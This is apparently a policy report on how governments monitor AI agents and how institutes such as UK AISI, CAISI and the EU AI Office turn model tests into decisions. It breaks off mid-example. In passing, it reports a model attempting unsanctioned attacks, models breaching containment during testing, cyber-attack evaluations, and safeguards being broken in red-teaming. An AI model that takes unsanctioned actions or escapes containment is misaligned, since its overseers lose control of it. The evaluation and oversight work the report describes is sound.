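A company can limit tracking by giving each account a different code for every website. It computes the code by hashing the account number, the website's name and a secret key together. Two websites then cannot match their records to follow one person, but the company can still identify the account when an investigator supplies a code.

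Logs are the most useful of these tools and the most intrusive. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to log agents' activity and make actions traceable to a particular system or user, CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports. A less intrusive log could keep the agent's actions for a year but delete the user's files after a few weeks, unless an incident occurs. A few weeks can be too short, though, since OpenAI took almost eight weeks to find the Medicare breach. Logs also don't help detect incidents if nobody reads them. Neal Swaelens, who runs Manifold Security, told Infosecurity Magazine that mandatory reporting would need proper oversight of what agents do as they run.

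Agent identifiers and logs don't reliably cover open-weight models, because people who run their own agents can omit the identifier and keep no logs. Websites could refuse unsigned requests from agents, but an agent can imitate an ordinary browser, and making everyone sign would end anonymous browsing.

### Use, jobs and the pace of AI research

Developers know how many tasks their models carry out, but governments usually don't. Governments also lack good measurements of how AI affects jobs and how much it speeds up AI research. Developers publish some of this information, but they choose the definitions and can stop at any time.

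Outsiders can measure some AI use without a developer's help. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, looked for AI-written text in 3,068 public documents from ten American and Chinese government-related sources. They used Pangram, a commercial detector that splits each document into sections and estimates the share written by AI. To check for false alarms, they used documents from 2021, before AI writing tools were common, and Pangram flagged almost nothing in them.

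By 2026, the average share was 7% in the Chinese sources (95% interval 2% to 12%) and 5% in the American ones (1% to 11%). The intervals overlap too much to show which government uses AI more. Four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The highest share, 13%, was at the Chinese regulator that writes many of the country's rules on generative AI. The White House science office showed no statistically significant signal, but only five of its documents were from 2026.

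The method is cheap, and journalists or universities could repeat it every month. It could also help check official disclosures. American agencies must publish lists of their AI uses, but the Defense Department and intelligence agencies are exempt, and auditors have found some lists incomplete. Atkinson and O'Bryan acknowledge that paraphrasing can defeat detectors and that independent evidence on Pangram's accuracy in Chinese is limited. Pangram also helped fund the study. Published text is also weak evidence of whether officials use AI for analysis or military planning.

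Developers' records of what people ask their models are a poor guide to AI's effect on employment. If accountants use AI for a third of their work, their firm might cut staff, or keep them and take on more clients. Statistics offices could link surveys of firms' AI use to payroll or tax records, then compare employment in firms that do and don't use AI. Suppose employment falls by 4% in firms that adopt AI and by 3% in similar firms that don't. The estimated effect of AI is then a fall of 1 percentage point, whereas looking only at adopters would suggest 4. Even this estimate could be wrong, because firms that adopt AI may have been planning cuts anyway.

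Research automation is harder for outsiders to measure, because the work happens inside a few companies. OpenAI's figures on how many research tasks its agents complete do not show how much faster its research goes. If AI speeds up a share f of researchers' working time by a factor of s, the overall speed-up is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI does half the work ten times as fast, research goes 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did that half instantly, research would only go twice as fast. An outsider estimating the speedup therefore needs to know how researchers divide their time, including the time they spend checking AI's work. Embedded evaluators could collect this data by randomly assigning similar tasks to staff with and without AI and timing both groups. The company would lose some productivity during the trial and might redact the results, as Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence.

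| Question | What developers hold | Who else could collect data |
|---|---|---|
| How much do people use AI? | Numbers of users and tasks | Statistics offices, through surveys of households and firms; universities and journalists, from public text |
| How does AI affect jobs? | Which tasks people bring to a model | Statistics offices and tax authorities, from employment and pay records linked to surveys |
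| How far does AI speed up AI research? | Agents' success rates and staff time | Embedded evaluators or government institutes, through timed trials inside companies |
| How often do agents cause harm? | Logs and numbers of tasks | Cyber agencies, from victims' reports; regulators, if the law lets them demand the number of tasks |

Statistics offices and tax authorities can begin monitoring without a developer's permission. Running timed trials and obtaining the task counts needed to calculate incident rates depend on access that most developers now give voluntarily, if at all.

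## How government institutes bring test results into decisions

Institutes such as UK AISI and CAISI can test unreleased models only when developers voluntarily give them access. An institute agrees terms with a developer, receives a model, tests it and tells the developer what it found. It may then brief ministers and security agencies, and publish some of the results. UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 went from announcement to ministerial letter in eight days, but most of what happened afterwards is hard to trace to the test.

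### From a test to a ministerial letter

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and kept it from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Indian Express reported in May that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access. No law required Anthropic to give it that access. Beaumont (2025), then the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian company Cohere had signed memorandums with the British government that included commitments to work with the institute.

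The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the results of two kinds of test. In the first, a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level versions, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

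Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%. Even at 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. The institute also expected better results with a larger computing budget, because the model was still making progress when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens.

But the simulated network was an easy target because it had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which was built around industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office computers before reaching that equipment, so the failure is poor evidence about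 its ability to attack a factory or power plant.

UK AISI published these findings six days after Anthropic's announcement. Two days later, the technology secretary and the security minister cited them in an open letter to business leaders. The letter, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), asked companies to discuss cyber risk at their next board meeting, obtain the government's Cyber Essentials certificate, and sign up for a free service that warns of possible attacks.

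Kendall and Jarvis accurately reported that Mythos Preview was far better at attacks than earlier models, but left out that the test networks lacked defences. They also wrote that "frontier model capabilities" were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The institute's estimates were about cyber capabilities, as The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* explains, but a business leader could easily have read the sentence as a claim about AI in general. The institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, though the ministers may have had a newer estimate. Doubling every eight months means growth of about 2.8 times a year, compared with 5.9 times at 4.7 months and 8 times at four.

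The advice to update software and control access did not depend on the exact figure, since both are worthwhile whether attackers' tools improve threefold or eightfold in a year. A decision about a fixed deadline, such as when a bank must replace an old system, would depend much more on getting the figure right.

### Effects shown and effects claimed

Several other things happened around the time of the test, and it would be easy to credit the institute with all of them.

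| Event in 2026 | Date | Evidence of a link to UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds the model from the public and starts a $100 million-plus initiative to secure critical software | 7 April | Weak, because both came before the institute published |
| Ministers write to business leaders | 15 April | Strong, because they cite the test |
| President Trump signs an order that sets up classified testing of models' cyber abilities | 2 June | Timing only |
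| A British minister tells the House of Lords that early access helped identify risks | 16 June | A claim that names no particular risk or repair |
| The UK government adds a clause on AI agents to its cyber security bill | October | Weak, because the clause concerns loss of control, which the test did not measure |

The letter is the test's clearest effect, but it did not require companies to act, and Kendall and Jarvis acknowledged that their advice was the same as for ordinary cyber threats. The test added urgency to that advice. To check whether companies responded, the government could compare applications for Cyber Essentials before and after 15 April, but it would be hard to separate the letter's effect from that of the heavy news coverage of Mythos.

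Anthropic's initiative, which Epoch AI described in a June review of the evidence on Mythos, began when the company announced the model. UK AISI shares findings with developers privately, so it could have influenced Anthropic before it published anything, but the dates don't show whether it did. In the Lords, a minister said that the institute was one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before release, and that this access had helped identify risks in advance (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). That may be true, but nobody outside government can check it without knowing which risks the minister meant.

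The use of private reports is easier to see when the institute tests safeguards. Xander Davies, who leads its team of attackers, told a reporter that developers try to fix the weaknesses his team finds and then report back. OpenAI changed its safeguards after the institute broke those of GPT-5.5. Findings about capability bear instead on who should have the model and how soon defenders need to prepare. They give the developer no fault to fix, and the developer, its customers and governments may disagree about what to do.

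They may also disagree about the finding. Epoch AI cites sceptics who noted that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and that its release had not led to a catastrophe. This is a fair reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but weaker evidence that neither model was dangerous, since only weeks had passed and GPT-5.5's safeguards blocked many requests.

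The Mythos case had one documented effect on policy, which was non-binding, and this seems fairly typical. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, traced what happened after evaluations by government institutes, universities and other outside testers. Stephen Casper and three co-authors collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports and classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a safety hazard. They found a documented policy response to 40 of the 211 (19%), and only one of the 40 involved binding action.

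Companies responded publicly even less often. Of 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, only 25 (14%) had a specific and proportionate response that the company had documented and attributed to the finding. The public can therefore rarely confirm a response. But 14% is a lower limit on how often companies respond, because the study would count a company that quietly repaired a fault as unresponsive. If companies had privately dealt with half of the other 154 findings, the real rate would be 57%.

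### Powers, money and access

UK AISI, CAISI and the EU's AI Office do overlapping work with very different resources and legal powers. CAISI has used the abbreviation CAISSI since it was renamed.

| | UK AISI | CAISI, now CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal power over developers | None | None | Can demand documents and access, require changes or withdrawal, and fine |
| Staff | About 100 in May 2026 | Small, with no permanent head in November 2026 | More than 125 in 2025, many of them on work other than supervision |
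| Money | About £66 million a year, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements with five developers | A legal right, for general-purpose models |
| Publication | Publishes many results and shares others only with agencies and companies | Publishes guidance, but stopped releasing its reports on models in 2026 | Receives developers' reports and must protect confidential information in them |

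An opinion article in Mint gives the figure for UK AISI's annual budget, and AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports the extra £120 million. Even before that increase, the British institute had roughly eight times the money of its American counterpart, though most of the leading developers are in the United States.

UK AISI has money and expertise but no control over model releases. If it found a model extremely dangerous, it would have to rely on the developer to act, or on ministers using some other law. Its researchers also do not receive information about how developers train the leading models. The AI Office has the opposite problem. It can order a provider to hand over a model, but then needs people who can test the model well enough to justify a fine. Its enforcement powers are only a few months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well it will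 use them.

Australia opened its own institute in 2026, but the Medicare breach suggests that the rest of government had not yet learned to involve it. China has institutes that study AI safety, as well as binding rules. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the internet regulator. Those rules mainly concern the content a service shows the public, so a developer can comply without showing that its model is safe from misuse by hackers.

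### CAISI's agreements and classified tests

CAISI signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can test models before and after release, and developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

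Officials from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. They also give regular feedback on the tests, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. Results feed into decisions more directly this way, because the agency that would have to respond to a new cyber threat can help design the test for it. But outsiders cannot tell what any of the 40 evaluations changed. Nor can they tell much from the number about how thorough the evaluations were, since each might be a few hours of standard questions or several weeks of attempted attacks.

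Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to strengthen federal systems against AI-enabled risks and to work with companies on AI security, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. It also requires national security agencies to develop a classified benchmark for cyber ability. If a model crosses the benchmark's threshold, developers taking part in the voluntary scheme are to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", which include operators of critical infrastructure.

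The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models and the agencies make the final decision. These centres already have defence contracts and secure facilities, and they do not depend on developers for money because their outside work is limited. The extra step would take time, which matters if the government has only 30 days. Checking the benchmark itself in advance would avoid most of that delay.

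CAISI's position has become less secure. In April a new director left after only days, and the next resigned after a few months. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) cites two former officials who said that the White House recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre no longer published reports on how safely particular systems performed.

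The centre still publishes some work. In October, the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, which it had developed with the centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale tested about 30 models, which typically answered half the questions correctly, while the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use. In November, the centre asked for comments on draft guidance about measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). Guidance and benchmarks help other people run tests, but they don't show what the government found when it tested a particular model, so the public can't use them to judge whether it responded sensibly.

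### What the international network does

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the United Kingdom, the United States, the EU, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. A minister told MPs in a debate that Britain has co-ordinated the network since December 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Superintelligent AI*, 2026). It was previously a network of AI safety institutes, and its new name reflects a narrower focus on how to measure AI systems.

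Its members compare methods and write shared guidance. Some have also tested the same models, as in the joint exercise on Llama 3.1. A small institute can adopt procedures that others have already tried, and a large one can check whether a result depends on its own set-up. Members are not entitled to a developer's unreleased models or to each other's confidential results.

Institutes can co-operate most easily when they don't need a developer's permission. UK AISI and CAISI could jointly test Kimi K3, for example, because Moonshot AI was about to let anyone download it. China, where Moonshot is based, is not in the network, but an expert from Beijing's AI safety institute co-led the World Internet Conference's assessment of 24 countries. The assessment found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses (World Internet Conference).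 A government that learned of a dangerous fault in a model would therefore often have no settled way to warn others, even if it belonged to the network.

### Who may test first

In September 2026, Britain's access to new American models briefly became uncertain, even though both countries belong to the network. When Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, it had for the first time left UK AISI out of pre-release testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, wrote to a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

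On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the new models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that the office asked because "they're American companies", and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. This account comes from ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which says neither company had replied to its request for confirmation. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) also reported the White House's request.

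The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with the institute's early test of Astra. Perhaps American testers also went first that time, or the policy was newer than the official suggested. In either case, the reports describe a request, not a legal order, and Britain had no legal right it could use to oppose that request.

A British test could be much less useful if it came after the American one. If American testers used a full 30 days and the developer then released the model immediately, British testers could start only once the model was public. A 30-day wait would also use up between a seventh and a quarter of the 4 to 7 months defenders have to prepare before open models catch up.

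The administration had reversed its position by 11 October, according to the Telegraph, as cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, Britain's AI minister, then said that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement did not establish that the institute had received the models it had missed in September. Asked how long access would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express).

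The talks may have restored access, but they did not give Britain a right to it. In November, a House of Commons committee still listed the lack of statutory access among the gaps in British rules.

### Independence from companies and ministers

An institute that needs permission to test a company's next model has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company over the current one. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that independent evaluation currently relies on the goodwill of a few valuable companies, and that evaluators risk capture by the industry because those companies control the terms. The paper is mainly about private evaluators, but the same argument applies to a public institute whose access depends on companies' consent, though a government can give such an institute a secure budget and impose consequences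 on companies that refuse.

UK AISI's record is somewhat reassuring. It has broken the safeguards of every leading system it has tested and said so publicly, and its finding that Astra attempted more unsanctioned attacks than earlier OpenAI models complicated OpenAI's claims of progress. Companies continued to work with it. But an institute that softened or withheld other findings could publish these same results, and outsiders cannot see UK AISI's private reports. If it regularly published how many findings it had sent to each developer and how many were still unresolved, outsiders could more easily notice if it was keeping quiet about some of them, and attackers would learn no details.

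Personal and financial ties need separate rules. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. The institute pays staff below its senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and some gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to work there and may one day want to go back. Matt Clifford, formerly the prime minister's AI adviser, now leads Anthropic's international affairs.

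The British government is also accepting help from companies that UK AISI tests. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that the government is providing £100 million for a new biosecurity laboratory, and that OpenAI and Anthropic will supply up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The article misprints the pounds as euros. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value. Still, a department that depends on those credits may be less willing to confront the companies over an unfavourable test result.

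Governments can also influence an institute by changing its purpose. In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which meant that evidence about discrimination by AI systems would have to come from elsewhere. Beaumont welcomed the clearer remit. The institute's work still extends beyond misuse by criminals and hostile states. Kyle, then the technology secretary, told Parliament that the government also had to consider risks from the models themselves, and the institute has continued to study sabotage and loss of control.

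The American centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, dropped "safety" from its name in 2025 and became CAISSI in 2026. Its new reporting line to the White House probably matters more than the name changes. Supporters argue that it could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Both could happen, and the public would have difficulty detecting altered or muted findings because the centre no longer publishes its reports on models.

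Jade Leung is both UK AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser, The Indian Express reported in May. An important result can therefore reach Downing Street without passing through several layers of officials. The arrangement also makes one person responsible for both producing evidence and advising on what to do about it.

Parliament has had slower access to the institute. In September, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* that the committee had asked in July to meet the institute and heard nothing definite for almost two months. The date it then received fell in a parliamentary recess. An institute that ministers can consult at once, but a committee cannot question for months, is mainly accountable to ministers, who might be embarrassed by its evidence about their decisions.

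### Whether institutes should have legal powers

In July 2025, Clark, then a technology minister, was asked whether the government would give UK AISI statutory powers, and replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, 2025, *AI Security Institute*). That makes sense for a tool that reads medical scans, because a health regulator understands the patients and the consequences of an error. But it does not cover a model that its developer has not yet released or uses only internally, because health and financial regulators have no point of use to supervise.

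Opponents of statutory powers can also argue that developers speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them. If test results could lead to a fine, a company may hesitate to share a version of its model without safeguards, and its lawyers may insist on approving every answer. UK AISI's close work with developers is consistent with this view. Beaumont reported that joint testing with OpenAI and Anthropic had uncovered dozens of weaknesses in their biological safeguards. This is not strong evidence, however, because UK AISI has never had statutory powers, so we cannot compare how developers would behave if it did. The EU's experience should help test the argument if the AI Office records how much developers give it beyond what the law requires.

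The case for giving institutes legal powers is strongest where voluntary co-operation has fallen short. UK AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards because OpenAI had sent it a wrongly configured version. With a right to test the final version, it could have insisted on a correct one. If developers had to answer each serious finding, institutes would know whether the 154 undocumented cases in the Belfer Center's study were neglected or quietly fixed. Casper and his co-authors recommend formal mechanisms for access, response and follow-up, based on oversight in industries such as transport and finance.

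An AI institute could influence decisions without becoming a regulator, as the US National Transportation Safety Board does in transport. The Board investigates crashes and makes recommendations, but it cannot write rules or fine an airline. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days to recommendations addressed to it. An AI institute could similarly have a right to test models and receive written replies, while a separate regulator decided on penalties. Developers would still have some reason for caution, since the regulator could use what the institute published. Ninety days would be too long to wait for a reply about a model that might be released in a month, so urgent findings would need a reply within days.

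A British law of this kind would have limited reach. It could make testing a condition of selling a model in the country, and a developer that wanted British customers would probably comply. But Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, and could have excluded British ones. If the White House had also asked the company to keep the model from foreign testers, Anthropic would have had to choose between a legal duty in Britain and the wishes of its own government. Parliament could give developers stronger reasons to grant access, but Britain would still need an agreement with the United States to guarantee early access.

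## How researchers outside government can inform decisions

UK AISI published its test of Claude Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, and ministers cited the results two days later. Researchers outside government rarely have such a direct way to reach ministers. The channels open to them differ in how much work they require, how long they take, and what a good contribution can change.

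| Channel | What the researcher puts in | Who receives it | How long it takes | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondment or fellowship | Full-time work | A department, agency or legislator's office | Often a year or two in post | Drafts, tests and daily advice |
| Institute grant | A research project | The institute that funds it | A year or more | The institute's methods |
| Consultation | A written reply | The body drafting a rule or guidance | Weeks to write, often months for an answer | Definitions, thresholds and wording |
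| Standards committee | Drafting and regular meetings | A standards body | Often three years or more | The procedure an auditor follows |
| Drafting of a code | Comments on successive drafts | The code's chairs and the regulator | About ten months for the EU's general-purpose code | What signatories promise to do |
| Expert panel | Part-time advice for a fixed term | A regulator, or many governments at once | Almost a year from call to appointment in the EU | A regulator's questions and methods |
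| Legislative testimony | Written evidence or an appearance | A committee | Days or weeks | Recommendations and amendments |
| Private briefing | A short note and a conversation | One official or adviser | Days | A decision already on that person's desk |
| Shared tool | Code and its upkeep | Anyone who runs tests | Weeks or months, then maintenance | How testers measure something |

Anyone can reply to a consultation. When a US agency makes a binding rule, it generally has to answer significant comments, and a court can overturn the rule if the agency ignores them. That duty doesn't cover voluntary guidance, such as CAISI's draft on measuring uplift. British parliamentary committees also accept written evidence from anyone, while US congressional committees choose their witnesses. The British government normally replies to its committees' reports within two months.

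Secondments are harder to get. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an American university can lend a researcher to a federal agency for up to two years, extendable to four. Such posts often require security checks and sometimes citizenship, which excludes many AI researchers. Grants reach more people. UK AISI's Alignment Project opened in July 2025 with £15 million for outside research and offered up to £1 million per project. However, results from a grant may come too late for a decision already under way.

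People usually join a standards committee through their national standards body, such as BSI in Britain, and the committee does not pay them. Companies can afford to send staff to meetings for years, but few university departments can. It was quicker and easier to join the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Nearly 1,000 people took part between September 2024 and July 2025, and the independent chairs published three drafts before the final version.

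### Sending a test instead of a paper

In May 2024, UK AISI released Inspect, its software for evaluating models, for anyone to use and modify. A test in Inspect has three main parts. The dataset holds the tasks, the solver determines how the model works on them (including its prompts and tools), and the scorer marks the results. Inspect runs the model and saves a log of each attempt.

Because the parts are separate, the institute can keep an outside researcher's tasks but replace the solver with a stronger agent. It can also run the test on an unreleased model that the researcher cannot access. Researchers can submit tests to a public collection called Inspect Evals, though the institute is not obliged to use them.

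Testers who share software can still get different scores if they choose different solvers or computing budgets. A bug in a shared scorer would also affect everyone who used it. To keep most of the tasks out of training data, a researcher could publish a few samples and give the rest to the institute privately.

### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act Scientific Panel advises the AI Office on general-purpose models. The Commission accepted applications from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and established the panel on 1 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on selection of experts for scientific panel*.

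The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the conditions for membership of the AI scientific panel. Members need current scientific or technical expertise. They cannot work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest. At least four-fifths must be nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The 60 members listed on the Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page include 11 from other countries, such as Canada, China and the United States. Members serve renewable two-year terms.

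The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a risk if a majority of its members (31 of 60) agree. The Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers to demand information, evaluate a model or restrict it. If 20 members support it, the panel can also ask for a company's documents, though the Office can refuse. The Commission pays members for tasks the AI Office requests, but the regulation provides no fee for alerts they prepare on their own initiative. Researchers who aren't members can give evidence if the panel holds a public hearing, which three members can request.

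The panel's advice has already informed a regulator's action. After a special meeting on 9 October 2026, members contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed. The Commission did not say which questions came from the panel, and it is too early to know whether the answers will lead to any penalty. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the investigation raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, an issue technical experts cannot settle.

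The AI Office probably needs the help. An EU lawmaker and an outside researcher quoted in The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* both want the office to have more technical expertise.

### International reports and panels

The United Nations panel has a wider audience but no comparable powers. More than 2,600 people applied for its 40 seats, according to Arab News' *UN chief nominates 40 experts*. Members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029. Citizen Portal reports that a UN official said they would be unpaid. The panel issued a preliminary report in July 2026 and will issue a full one in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

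The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes the panel's role as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". No government has to respond to its findings. The UN General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, but the United States, where most leading developers are based, voted against (Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026)).

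The International AI Safety Report has no open application process. Its writing team invites experts, and governments nominate people to an advisory panel. Most other researchers can contribute only by publishing work that the writers might cite.

Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, drew on a meeting in Singapore in May. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of AI companies and government institutes. The document sorts research priorities by policy area, so an official responsible for one area can see which research might help. The areas are:

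- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- open-weight models
- loss of control and the automation of AI development

The priorities for biological and chemical security, for example, include uplift studies paired with practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. The contributors consider the science of child safety comparatively mature and see standardisation and adoption as the main obstacles. Researchers in that area may therefore help more by joining a standards committee than by developing a new detector.

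These bodies overlap in membership. Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and sits on both the EU panel and the steering committee of the Singapore Consensus. If all three agree, officials should not count them as three independent opinions.

### Whether officials use research

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, tested this on Brazilian mayors. At a convention attended by the mayors of 1,818 municipalities, they randomly chose 881 and invited them to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. Earlier randomized trials had shown that such letters work. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities to ask whether they used reminders.

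Attending the session raised adoption by 10.3 percentage points, compared with a control group rate of 31.7%. The standard error was 5.3 points, so the 95% interval runs from just below zero to about 21 points. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors attended, so the effect of an invitation was about 3.9 points, or one extra municipality adopting for every 26 invitations.

In a separate experiment, mayors and other municipal officials were willing to give up lottery tickets to learn the results of studies on early childhood programmes. They offered more for larger studies and changed their beliefs more after reading them, though probably by less than they should have according to statistical theory. About a quarter did not change their beliefs.

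The mayors' experiment is encouraging, but a briefing would probably have less effect on most AI policy. Reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial, a mayor can introduce them without a new law, and a trusted association hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. The letters are reasonably comparable to a letter asking companies to obtain an existing security certificate, but not to a law that lets a regulator block the release of a model. Such a law needs a legislature's approval, and developers may oppose it.

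*Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2023) followed up 73 randomized trials that 30 US cities had run with the Behavioural Insights Team, which applies behavioural science to public services. The trials tested letters and other messages. The cities later adopted a tested version in only 27% of cases, even though their own officials had helped to produce the evidence.

| Feature of the trial | Share of trials in which the city adopted the change |
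|---|---|
| The result was positive and statistically significant | 30% |
| The result was positive but not statistically significant | 25% |
| The result was negative | 25% |
| The city's contact for the trial still worked there | 33% |
| The contact had left | 19% |
| The trial altered a message the city already sent | 67% (14 of 21) |
| The trial introduced a new message | 12% (6 of 52) |

The strength of the evidence made little difference, while whether the message already existed made far more than the 11-point difference that researchers and behavioural specialists had predicted. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to organisational inertia. A city that already sends a letter has staff and a routine for sending it, so it only needs to change the words. When the team asked city employees what would help them adopt successful changes, the employees ranked stronger evidence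 among the least useful options and named support from decision-makers as a key one.

The cities did not choose at random which trials would use existing messages, so something else could explain part of the gap, although the gap did not shrink when the team controlled for other features. The exact percentages are unlikely to apply to AI, but the mechanism seems more likely to, because large agencies also have routines and limited staff. For example, adding an "AI agent involved" field to an existing incident form should be easier than creating a new reporting system. Staff turnover matters too, because CAISSI lost two directors within months in 2026, and a researcher who knew only the director would have had to start again.

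### AI policies that changed and one that did not

US export controls on chips are a clear example of technical evidence changing a binding AI rule. The October 2022 controls covered only chips that combined high performance with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia's A800, which had slower links, complied. In October 2023, the government removed the limit on link speed and added a measure of performance per unit of chip area. It already had the power to control chips, so it could replace one specification with another.

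California shows how experts can change policy more broadly. After the governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he asked a group led by three academics and policy experts to advise on frontier AI. The group's June 2025 report supported transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. That September, he signed SB 53, which included all three. The group had an unusual advantage because the governor who would sign or veto the next bill had asked for its advice.

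It is harder to establish that researchers influenced decisions in Britain. Ministers added their clause on AI agents after the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had called for AI companies to report incidents. But they may have acted mainly because of the summer's break-ins, and the clause did not require developers to report incidents.

By 2024, researchers had described the main ways to remove text watermarks but had not offered a more robust replacement, and the EU's 2026 code still commits signatories to using them. This commitment may be defensible, since watermarks can still help detect casual copying, but the code did not adopt a minimum detection rate.

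These cases are too few to show how often research succeeds. The Belfer Center's study is a better guide, and it found a documented policy response to about a fifth of adverse findings.

### Turning an uncertain result into a one-page note

Suppose researchers find that a new open-weight model took over a simulated hospital network in 2 of 10 attempts. The 95% interval for its true success rate runs from 2.5% to 56%. A health ministry already plans to upgrade the networks of 200 hospitals in July and could pay to bring the work forward to January. All the figures in this example are invented.

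Forty hospitals have systems that anyone can reach from the internet. Upgrading those early would cost £0.5 million, and upgrading the other 160 early would cost £2.5 million. Analysts expect 15 attacks with the model on each group before July, and each success would cost about £2 million. If the upgrade stops these attacks, acting early saves money whenever the success rate is above

cost of acting early / (expected attacks × loss per success)

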